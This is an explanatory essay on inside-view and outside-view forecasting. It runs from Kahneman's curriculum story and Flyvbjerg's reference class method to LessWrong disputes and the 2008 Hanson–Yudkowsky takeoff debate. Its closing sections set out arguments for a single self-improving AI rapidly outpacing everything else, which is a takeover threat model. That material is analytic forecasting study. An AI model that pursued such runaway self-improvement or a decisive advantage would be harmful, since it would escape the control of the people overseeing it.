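# Inside-view reasoning and distrust of reference classes among rationalist AI forecasters

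## What the inside view, the outside view and a reference class are

The inside view and the outside view are two ways of making a forecast. A person taking the inside view studies the parts of the case at hand and the causes at work in it to predict how it will unfold. A person taking the outside view starts by setting those details aside and checking how a group of similar past cases turned out. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky drew the distinction in the 1970s, while studying why people misjudge their own plans. It later became a regular subject of argument among AI forecasters, especially the rationalists, a loose community of writers, programmers and researchers around the website LessWrong.

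The rationalist community grew out of the Sequences, several hundred essays on reasoning, science and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, published mostly between 2006 and 2009. Many of them explain psychological research on bias, and in one from 2007 Yudkowsky told planners to trust the outside view. Rationalists who forecast AI argue mainly about timelines and takeoff. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing any desk job as well as a person can. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and forecasters disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be. On both subjects, many rationalists came to trust causal models of AI more than the record of earlier technologies.

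### Kahneman's curriculum team

In the 1970s Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgment and decision making, and he gathered a team to write it. He recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of weekly meetings the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years, all between one and a half and two and a half.

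Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, a team member and an expert in curriculum development, to think of other teams that had started from scratch and reached the same stage. Fox said about 40% of them had never finished. The rest, as far as he could recall, had needed another seven to ten years. He thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and the book was never used.

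The two-year estimates came from the inside view. The members knew how many chapters they planned and how long the existing ones had taken, and the cautious among them probably added a few months. Fox's recollections of other curriculum teams supplied the outside view. Those teams were his reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups the present one. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the reference class. Here, the base rate of failure was 40%.

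Kahneman calls the base rate a baseline, the prediction to make when one knows nothing about a case except its category. Forecasters can then adjust it for the details of the case. Someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start from the average for women in the city, and guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team.

The story is weak evidence. Fox was relying on his memory of a handful of teams, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the resulting forecast a fluke that should not count in the method's favour. Yet Fox already knew the relevant history when he wrote down his own estimate, and he still chose roughly the same number as everyone else.

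### Singular and distributional data

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) set out the theory behind the story in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. They distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the particular case, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of novels in general are distributional. They argued that people rely on singular information even when they have little of it, and that this leads to the planning fallacy, in which scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take despite long experience of missing their own schedules.

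Part of their explanation is that small risks add up. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but if there were ten independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Planners who picture the work step by step tend to miss this. Asking how long such buildings usually take accounts for the mishaps without having to name them, because past completion times already include the delays they caused.

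Kahneman and Tversky wrote of an "internal" and an "external" approach. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, which Kahneman published with Dan Lovallo in 1993, uses the present terms, "inside view" and "outside view". It attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, in which forecasters anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios.

The 1977 report also contains a recipe for combining the two kinds of information. The forecaster picks a reference class, estimates the spread of outcomes in it, makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well estimates of that sort predict outcomes, and then moves the estimate towards the class average:

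corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Suppose a publisher expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, books of its kind sell 4,000 on average, and the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky turn that success rate into a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, so the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. The forecast would be the average of 4,000 if ρ were zero and the publisher's own 12,000 if ρ were one. A forecaster who trusts a causal model over the base rate is claiming a high ρ for the model. The best evidence for that claim is a record of past predictions and results, but someone forecasting something that has never happened before will have little of that evidence.

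An expert might object that forecasts made this way stay close to the average and almost never predict an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few real exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others, and that in most situations this does more harm than good. Their reply is most convincing for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, and less so for someone facing a single question where missing the exception would do serious harm.

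They also acknowledged that distributional data are not always available. They called some problems "essentially unique", such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of an effective cure for leukemia. An expert has only singular information about these. Long-range forecasts generally lack directly relevant distributions, because those also lie in the future. Changing the question sometimes helps. Development projects in different technologies may have nothing in common in their absolute costs but be quite comparable in the percentage by which they exceed their budgets. Both sides of the later dispute over AI could find support in this report.

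### Experiments on the planning fallacy

The best-known tests used students and their deadlines. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were near the end of an honours thesis and asked them to predict, as accurately as possible, when they would hand it in. On average the students expected to need 33.9 days but took 55.5, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. About 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished even by then.

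Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between prediction and result. Their inside views therefore ranked them quite well against one another, even though about 70% of the dates were too early.

In another of the studies, Buehler and his co-authors tried to correct the optimism. They gave 123 students a computer exercise that took about an hour, due in one or two weeks, and asked when each would complete it. A control group only made the prediction. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish if they followed their usual habits and described a plausible way that would happen.

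| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and linked them to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 |

Remembering the past did almost nothing by itself. Students who had just reported that they usually finish about a day before a deadline still predicted that they would finish early. Linking the past to the task removed the optimism, but individual predictions missed by as much as before, now in both directions. Buehler and colleagues point out that students would have been far too pessimistic if they had based their forecasts only on their typical finishing times. So in this experiment the outside view corrected the group's shared optimism but did not make individual forecasts more precise.

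### Flyvbjerg's method for building projects

Governments have used the outside view on a larger scale. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) sets out a three-step procedure he calls reference class forecasting, which the UK Department for Transport adopted in 2004.

1. The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one. For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects.
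2. The forecaster establishes how the outcomes in that class spread out. Of the roads, 40% overran their budgets by at most 10%, and 80% by at most 32%.
3. The forecaster places the new project in that distribution. In practice this means adding a percentage, the "uplift", to the planners' own estimate, and its size depends on how much risk of an overrun the funder will accept.

| Type of project | Uplift at 50% risk of overrun | At 20% risk | At 10% risk |
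|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 40% | 57% | 68% |

The first recorded use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2. The promoters had added £64 million for contingencies and optimism to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the base cost and calculated that the project needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it (255 × 1.40), or £400 million for an 80% chance (255 × 1.57). Arup considered both figures low because the department intended the uplifts for projects with a finished business case, which the tram did not yet have.

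Nobody making this calculation asks what might go wrong with the tram. Planners may argue for a smaller uplift, but Flyvbjerg says they need evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the people who planned the projects in the reference class.

The Edinburgh figures illustrate the method but don't test its accuracy, because the line was still unbuilt when Flyvbjerg wrote. He attributes the record of overruns partly to honest optimism and partly to promoters who deliberately understate costs to win approval, so the overruns are only partly evidence of how sincere forecasters err. He also accepts that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. He thinks this matters little for most projects, because they use well-known technology even when the local team has never built anything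 similar.

### The reference class problem

Arup easily classed a tram as rail, but many cases have no obvious reference class. The Victorian logician John Venn pointed out that every person or event has an indefinite number of properties, and that each property places it in a different class with its own statistics. The base rates of these classes differ, and the rates alone give no ground for choosing among them. Philosophers now call this the reference class problem.

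Venn's example, with figures he made up, is an Englishman with consumption (tuberculosis) who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that nine in ten English people who live there suffer for it, and that nine in ten consumptives who live there benefit. The man has a 90% chance of harm if he is counted among the English, but a 90% chance of improvement if he is counted among the consumptives. Both statistics can be accurate without showing how English consumptives fare. If 100 out of every 1,000 English residents are consumptive, the 900 who suffer might be exactly the 900 without consumption, or they might include all 100 consumptives. Likewise, if the English make up a tenth of the consumptives on the island, the tenth of consumptives who don't benefit might include all of the English or none of them. The share of English consumptives who benefit could therefore be anywhere from 0 to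 100%.

Narrowing the class to consumptive Englishmen would fit the man better, but each added detail leaves fewer cases to count, and the class that fits him best contains only him. Kahneman and Tversky described the same trade-off in predicting a novel's sales. The novel could be grouped with the author's other novels, with books on the same topic or with hardcover fiction generally. The closest class may be too small, while the largest is too mixed.

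Without the narrower statistics, most people would go by the state of the man's lungs, because they think lungs matter more to health than birthplace does. That is a sensible judgment about causes, but it isn't in either table of figures. Choosing a reference class therefore requires a little inside-view reasoning.

More data do not always solve the reference class problem, and neither does a different theory of probability. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, not only the one that defines it as a frequency. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. The traveller then has one probability of harm given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive. The two don't contradict each other, but he still has to decide which one to act on.

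A dispute of this kind might shift the tram's budget by a few tens of millions of pounds, but it can decide an entire AI forecast, because no one can point to a set of events obviously similar to AI. *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that people who try the outside view on something truly new end up arguing over which past cases count as similar.

### Base rates, trend lines and deference to experts

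Usage has loosened since the 1970s. LessWrong's entry *inside outside view* notes that the possible meaning of "outside view" has expanded beyond forecasts from similar cases. *Inside vs. outside view*, an entry in the wiki of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the same people write, mentions a 2021 proposal by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo to replace the terms. People often call continuing a trend line or deferring to experts an outside view, but the curriculum story shows that neither is the same as using a base rate.

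Fox got his estimate of seven to ten years from a base rate, by looking at what had happened to other teams. His team extrapolated a trend. Its members knew how long two chapters had taken and projected that pace over the rest of the book. Kahneman counts this as part of the inside view and blames it for some of the error, since the early chapters were the easy ones and enthusiasm was at its height. Trend extrapolation continues a measured curve and need not involve a reference class. A forecaster can add one by asking how often similar curves have kept going, but must then decide which curves count as similar.

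Deference would have meant replacing one's own estimate with that of Fox, the most qualified person in the room. His estimate was about two years until Kahneman questioned him about other teams.

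## How LessWrong went from recommending the outside view to limiting it, 2007–2013

In 2007, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky and the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson urged readers to check how similar efforts had turned out before trusting a plan, as Kahneman had made Fox do. Yudkowsky's essays moved to LessWrong in 2009, and by early 2010 its contributors were arguing over whether this advice made it irrational to believe in superhuman AI.

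### The advice of 2007

Hanson wrote first, in July. While doing a 1,500-piece jigsaw puzzle, he several times felt almost sure that pieces were missing, because he had tried every place a piece could go. A relative had already done the puzzle, so this was possible, but it was more likely that he had overlooked something, just as programmers who blame the compiler have usually made the mistake themselves. One reader suggested that after accepting an outside view, people should go back to the details and work out how it could be right. Hanson agreed that this could add information if people could resist relying too much on the details.

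Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* followed in September 2007. It describes experiments in which more detailed planning made forecasts worse. People who described where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Asking for caution didn't help much. *Planning Fallacy* reports that when students named the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project, only 13%, 19% and 45% of them met those dates.

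Yudkowsky's remedy was the outside view. He warned that the resulting time estimate would sound hideously long but would be true. He thought the remedy would fail for messes as large as Denver International Airport, which opened 16 months late and $2 billion over budget. This exception is odd, since Flyvbjerg designed his uplifts for large public projects. Yudkowsky also limited the advice to projects broadly similar to earlier ones, and the later dispute was about that condition.

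A reader soon found a weakness in one of his examples, in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they said they usually did. The reader pointed out that the deadline forced them to finish. If the faculty had granted another week, most would have finished a day before the new deadline. Their record therefore helps predict when they will finish an essay with a deadline, but would be little use for an essay without one.

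### Similar causes as the condition

In June 2008, early in his debate with Yudkowsky about takeoff, Hanson used past jumps in economic growth to forecast the effects of AI. Yudkowsky answered with a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain* (2008). It borrows the argument from Plato's *Phaedo* that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must likewise come from death, and souls must survive. When Phaecrinon objects that death is not much like sleep, Yudkowsky's Plato draws on research about planning and replies that managers of late software projects also point out differences.

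Phaecrinon replies that the outside view works when the new case has causes similar to those of the old ones. Writing one textbook involves the same sort of difficulties as writing another, and Christmas shopping changes little from year to year. But someone who always finishes the shopping a day early shouldn't expect to finish a textbook a day early. He then distinguishes three kinds of problem.

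| Problem | Method | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| A new design made of well-understood parts, such as a bridge | Inside view | Engineers regularly predict the results with great precision |
| A familiar task whose details nobody can calculate, such as writing a textbook | Outside view | Many people have done it, and their forecasts are usually too optimistic |
| A poorly understood process unlike any other | Perhaps neither, or a very cautious inside view | People cannot agree on what it resembles |

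Life and death belong in the last row. A candle burns out and does not relight the next day, so someone who compares life to a candle will conclude that the soul perishes. Data on candles or sleepers can't show which comparison is right. Phaecrinon thinks people who argue about internal causes are at least arguing about the same thing, and can eventually test their claims.

Yudkowsky gave Plato some good replies and the last word. Plato says that we trust engineers' calculations because they have often succeeded before, which is itself an outside view. People who reason about the insides of an AI that nobody has built have no such record. He also says that a poor estimate may still be the best one available, as when someone who has only watched people sleep has to guess how long a cat will sleep. He adds that two people who agree about internal causes may both be wrong.

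Hanson took the dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain* personally, and objected in the comments to the suggestion that studies of past economic transitions were surface analogies, no more trustworthy than Plato's. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's principles were deep for human economies, but that applying them to a world after human-level AI was still an analogy. The argument continued in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (2008), where Hanson protested that he had already explained the growth pattern by deeper causes. Hanson wrote in *Parsing The Parable* (2008) that inside and outside views are typically about equally valuable.

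Both men therefore accepted that causes matter. They disagreed about whether the causes of past growth would still operate once machines did the thinking, and a base rate can't settle that. This makes Yudkowsky's condition hard to apply impartially, because people who already expect AI to be unprecedented will also tend to judge that no precedent qualifies. One reader suggested that people might use an inside view to estimate how powerful AI could become, and an outside view to estimate how far a small team was likely to get in building it. The reader's answer to the second question was "very little".

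### Reference class tennis

The earliest traceable use of the phrase "reference class tennis" comes from an argument about climate science. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009), the LessWrong contributor taw asked how far to trust climate scientists. Taw thought they were probably right if classed as mainstream scientists, but much less reliable if grouped with scientists in politicised fields or with people who predicted disaster from overpopulation and peak oil. Taw ended the post by asking whether this problem "kills" reference class forecasting as a general technique. One reader disputed the list of failed predictions, saying that taw had confused predictions in the media with the scientific consensus.

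Yudkowsky commented that disputes between would-be rationalists often end in reference class tennis, in which each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion. He suspected that this happens because people rely partly on intuitions they can't show to others, so they point to cases they find similar instead. His own rule was to stop comparing and examine the thing's internal causes. taw replied that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view one can realistically expect.

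Yudkowsky then linked to his 2008 essay on the "weak inside view", his name for using a causal model to reach rough qualitative conclusions without precise numbers or dates. When taw asked for evidence that this was considerably better than chance, Hanson said he was sceptical too. He suggested that someone list past disputes with their dates, record what each style of reasoning implied at the time, and count how often each was right. He acknowledged that this was an outside view of the question.

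Six weeks later, in January 2010, taw applied the outside view to LessWrong's own beliefs. One of them was belief in a singularity, a term Yudkowsky usually took to mean an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. The outcomes of similar cases are a better guide than reasoning about particulars, even when the right class is hard to find.
2. Belief in a singularity is a belief in the coming of a new world, good or evil.
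3. Many people have held such beliefs, and none of the beliefs has come true.
4. The chance of a singularity is therefore very low.

Yudkowsky replied by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past. He said that this class also had a success rate of zero, and invited taw to respond. Other readers cited the Industrial Revolution as a new world that did arrive, but taw answered that such changes had been slow and gradual. Another reader objected to Yudkowsky's class, since someone can doubt that a singularity is coming without believing that everything will stay the same. The participants had by then compared AI with several things without learning anything new about it.

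One reader asked the more useful question of why reference classes work at all, and answered that things that look alike often share hidden causes, which determine what happens to them. The reader's example was cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Cryonics looks hopeless when classed with elixirs of life, but better when classed with medical procedures backed by accepted science. By the same reasoning, old prophecies are evidence about AI only to the extent that people believe in a singularity for the same reasons earlier people believed in prophecies.

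A short record of failure also rules out little. If each such prediction had an independent 5% chance of coming true, 20 of them would all fail about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and 100 would all fail less than 1% of the time. The class was "huge", according to taw, but he did not list its members, so readers could not tell how many independent failures it contained.

He also thought the outside view made the chance of AI itself negligible, which now looks wrong. By the time of *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a later LessWrong post, AI models could draft an academic paper or prove a lemma in an afternoon. Those abilities do not prove the further claim that an intelligence explosion will occur.

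Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer on 24 February 2010. He called the appeal to the outside view a "conversation-halter", a move that ends an argument by making it look improper to continue. His main example was a student who had planned to finish three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, had actually finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early, and now planned to finish the next one 8 days early. He reasoned roughly like this:

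1. We can predict that the student will finish about one day early and leave it there. The past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and probably have the same causes, like balls drawn from one barrel.
2. The proposed precedents for self-improving AI differ from it far more than one assignment differs from another.
3. The experiments in favour of the outside view tested cases like the student's. They do not show that forecasts of AI improve when people ignore other arguments.
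4. Nobody is therefore entitled to take a base rate for AI and dismiss everything else as excuses or showing off.

He illustrated the problem with reference classes that pointed in different directions, including one of his own.

| Player | Past cases grouped with self-improving AI | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | No singularity |
| Hanson | Earlier jumps in economic growth | The whole economy speeds up, doubling every week or two |
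| Yudkowsky | The origin of life, and the appearance of human design alongside evolution | A change so large that forecasts of continuity look absurdly cautious |

Yudkowsky wrote that, whatever happened, people could say afterwards that AI had resembled the precedent that fitted and differed from the others. He preferred to rely on none of these precedents and to make vague causal predictions, such as that some AI would eventually improve itself locally rather than accelerate along with the whole economy.

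Hanson replied that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to end the discussion. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't, but stood by his complaint about a 2008 passage telling readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception. Hanson also said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, with outside views using surface concepts whose value is widely known, and inside views using more internal concepts and longer chains of inference.

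Another reader disputed the third step of Yudkowsky's argument by citing the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found that simple statistical models generally beat political experts and that experts committed to one grand theory did especially badly. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Tetlock's book, said he would be very suspicious if the models had been built in retrospect, and attributed some of the experts' failures to bad incentives. Tetlock's results extend the case against expert intuition well beyond homework, although political events recur far more often than new kinds of mind appear.

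### What the charge of tennis refutes

Yudkowsky's complaint is a valid objection to picking one reference class and treating its answer as final, but it does not show that past cases contain no information about AI. If several plausible classes gave similar answers, the choice among them would hardly matter. The classes proposed for AI give very different answers, though, and people often choose one after deciding what they think.

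In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, taw noted that this freedom stops being a problem if both sides agree on the classes in advance, as they can for the cost of public works. Hanson's answer, quoted in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, was to prefer categories that a substantial intellectual community has already found useful on related problems. He argued that new abstractions are easy to invent and are best tested on subjects we know a lot about. By that standard, the growth of economies is a better source of precedents than a collection of prophecies. But this doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection that a category can work well for human economies and fail for what comes after them.

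More data would not help much either, because the arrival of advanced AI is a single case. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, argue that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case.

Causal reasoning has a similar weakness, since two people can choose different causal models as easily as different reference classes. Yudkowsky thought they could at least argue productively by asking what would happen if someone took a particular step. A LessWrong reader called this another way to win at reference class tennis, by putting AI in the class of things best understood through low-level details. Whether AI belongs there depends on how well such reasoning has worked on comparable subjects, and Hanson had asked for that track record in 2009.

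### Muehlhauser's use of many outside views

In July 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, proposed a way to keep reference classes without depending on one. The procedure in *Model Combination and Adjustment* has three steps:

1. Collect several outside views of the question.
2. Combine them, giving more weight to those that are more relevant and predict more reliably.
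3. Adjust the result, carefully, for anything specific that one knows about the case.

Muehlhauser gives the example of choosing a restaurant in San Francisco. He can forecast how much he will enjoy a meal from online reviews, from a friend's opinion, or from his usual liking for Asian food. Combining these outside views leads him to choose a Thai restaurant. Then someone gives him a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. None of the outside views accounted for this, so he uses what he knows about the fruit to predict that he won't enjoy the Thai food right now.

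He deliberately chose the word "combination" over "averaging". Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it alone is correct, so as evidence comes in, nearly all the weight can end up on one model even if every model is partly wrong. Bayesian model combination instead assigns probabilities to mixtures of models, and it gave better predictions in the tests discussed in the comments on the essay.

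Suppose three reference classes put the chance of some advance in AI at 0%, 5% and 40%. A forecaster who gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 arrives at 9.5%. A second forecaster who swaps the first and last weights arrives at 21.5%. They still disagree, but by less than if each had insisted on a favourite class. Nobody has watched advanced AI arrive even once, so forecasters can't learn the weights from experience, as a diner learns over many meals whose recommendations to trust, and the weights remain largely a matter of judgment.

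Muehlhauser agreed with Yudkowsky that an outside view works best when the past cases have a similar causal structure. He added that an inside view works best when people understand the causes well but know of few similar cases. His example was the speed of individual computer processors, which had risen for decades. Continuing the trend (which he called an outside view, though it is strictly trend extrapolation) suggested that speeds would keep rising. Engineers who understood the physics could see problems with power and heat approaching, and the trend broke in 2004.

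A reader suspected that the example relied on hindsight. A researcher studying the semiconductor industry's forecasts for another of Muehlhauser's projects later reported in the comments that the industry had identified the main obstacles well in advance and warned that progress might stall in about 2003 to 2005. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that it would, and the industry's reports from 2001 to 2005 still gave processor speeds that turned out far too high, although they described these as targets. The example therefore supports a weak inside view better than a strong one, since the engineers saw the danger of a stall but did not confidently predict it.

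Muehlhauser also recommended saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", to remind people that there is more than one. A later LessWrong essay, *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), again argued for consulting many reference classes.

### How far Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky had exempted AI from the outside view two years before he gave the advice of 2007, so the essays are less of a retreat from that advice than they appear when read in order. In October 2005, Hanson started a thread called *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* on a futurist mailing list. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will happen instead of checking how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky replied that an outside view needs data close to independent draws from a single distribution. "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive," he wrote.

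Hanson offered a reference class anyway: predicted events that the forecaster had called unprecedented. One could count how many happened and measure how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of the result when he chose the class. He asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He said you have an outside view when you can look up the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

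Yudkowsky recommended the outside view for repeated tasks and rejected it for unprecedented ones throughout this period, so he did not change his mind about AI. Readers noticed the limit more once the subject moved from student essays to machines. The 2008 dialogue did refine the condition for using the outside view, from nearly identical draws to cases with similar causes. LessWrong as a whole had not turned against reference classes either. Readers upvoted taw's 2010 post enough that one opponent asked why, and another reader thought the community's main division was between "Hansonians", who trusted outside views more, and "Yudkowskians".

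Yudkowsky's consistency doesn't show that he was right to exempt AI from the outside view. Hanson had quoted Kahneman and Lovallo in 2005 on people's tendency to treat important problems as unique even when they have the information for an outside view. He had also argued that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

Yudkowsky did become more willing to estimate when AI would arrive. In 2005 he said that anyone who tried to put a number on it was "screwed". When a reader of the 2010 essay asked whether "eventually" was the only estimate he had, he answered that his probabilities peaked 20 to 40 years ahead, or about 2030 to 2050, with a long tail after that. He did not explain how he arrived at those figures.

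## Hanson and Yudkowsky on how fast AI would take off, 2008

At a conference in Oxford in 2008, Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory of AI against the growth rates of past economies. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky (2008) admits this surprised him, because it had never occurred to him that his theory should produce numbers.

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias, in an exchange now called the AI-Foom debate. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI improving itself within weeks or hours until it is far smarter than anything else. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century and would have an almost unprecedented impact. They disagreed most about whether a single AI might suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky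 put it above 10%.

### Doubling times under foraging, farming and industry

Hanson treated economic history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth, or growth modes, separated by rare and rapid transitions. He explained the idea to a general audience in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008). The human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million during roughly two million years of hunting and gathering, doubling about once every quarter of a million years. Population can stand in for output here because most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson estimated the later doubling times from reconstructions of world output.

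| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

If the next transition speeds up growth by a factor in the same range, 60 to 250, the economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years (about 5,480 days) to between 22 and 91 days, or about three weeks to three months.

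Hanson's article gives a shorter range, a week to a month, probably because of his earlier technical work. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) estimated that the industrial mode had not fully arrived and that its underlying doubling time was 6.3 years. Dividing 6.3 years by the same factors gives 9 to 38 days.

The date of the transition is much less certain. If industry lasts for about as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode is already overdue. Hanson also considered an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which lasted for 16 doublings. If industry also lasts for 16, the next transition comes in about 2075.

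Hanson checked his 1998 models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. One of them, a simple sum of exponentials, predicted that the world economy would grow 35-fold over the 20th century, and it grew 37-fold. The model he preferred, which allows for slow transitions, predicted only 22-fold growth. Fitted to all the data, that model puts the midpoint of the shift to industry in 2020, with growth of about 5.7% a year, halfway between the farming and industrial rates. But the world economy has grown at roughly 3% a year since 2008.

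Either model may describe the past well and still predict the next transition poorly. The data series has 54 points, but the range of speed-ups comes from two events.

### Radical change without a single winner

Hanson's outside view allowed for very fast growth. He calculated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first visible change, and could grow a million-fold in the two years after that.

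He then asked what could cause such a jump. Improving one sector would not be enough, because each is a small part of the economy. Even extraordinary nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of US output. But every sector uses human labour, and wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Machines that could do most mental work as well as people would therefore transform the economy, even if they never became smarter. Factories could make these new workers much faster than families can raise children. Hanson expected the machines to be emulations, computer models of scanned human brains.

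Hanson thought the gains would be spread widely. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a post from June 2008, he argued that the advantage of being first had shrunk with each transition. He suggested three reasons. Fewer generations now pass during each doubling, which leaves early adopters less time to outbreed everyone else. People have become better at copying ideas, so a new method can spread without the group that has it displacing its neighbours. Economies also depend more on one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson concluded that the next transition would bring moderate inequality, not an AI in a basement taking over the world.

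A reader objected that others could easily work out how a new farming or industrial technique worked, while an AI's owner can keep its code on a private server. The objection is serious because it removes one of the causes Hanson used to explain the pattern. It also shows how much his outside view already relied on causal reasoning, since the doubling times suggest how fast the economy might grow but not who would own the machines.

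### Yudkowsky's causal case for a local takeoff

Hanson plotted output against time. Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong quantities and wanted to compare the work that goes into finding good designs with the designs that come out. He called anything that finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones an optimization process. Natural selection and human thought are both examples.

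Yudkowsky argued that evolution and human intelligence had hardly changed throughout history as processes of design, even as their products improved. Evolution produced cats without cats changing how evolution works, and modern scientists have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. Progress still accelerated, because one discovery opens the way to others and a few inventions, such as sex and science, did improve the search itself. An AI able to rewrite its own code would repeatedly improve its ability to design as well as its designs, a process called recursive self-improvement.

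Yudkowsky compared recursive self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $100 over ten years if the owner spends each payment. If the owner uses the payments to buy more bonds, the income grows exponentially. Human progress already accelerates with unchanging brains, so he expected progress to become faster than exponential if it also improved the brains doing the work.

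Yudkowsky thought a self-improving AI would take off only if it passed a threshold, which he explained with a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average, a chain started by one neutron produces about 1,700 in total (1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994)) and dies out. If each releases 1.0006, the chain keeps growing. A weak AI might likewise make a few improvements and stall, while a slightly better one could keep going. The comparison shows that a smooth increase in ability can have an abrupt result, but it does not show that AI will stay above the threshold. If improvements get harder to find, the average number of further improvements each one leads to can fall below one again.

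Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence against such diminishing returns. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzees', and the later steps of human evolution did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. Better minds therefore did not seem to require exponentially more effort, at least up to the human level. Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show this. He asked whether any published research supported it, and Yudkowsky did not know of any.

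Yudkowsky also expected a jump because an AI could gain hardware quickly. Hominid brains grew about five-fold over five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes.

Yudkowsky had a separate argument for why one AI would pull ahead of all the others, based on the state of the field in 2008. AI programs had such different designs that they could not exchange what they had learned, and an improvement to one was of little use to another, so each AI's gains would stay with it. He also doubted that anyone could build an AI that matched people at just one demanding job, such as biological research, because he thought human abilities depend on a whole mind. He compared such an AI to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

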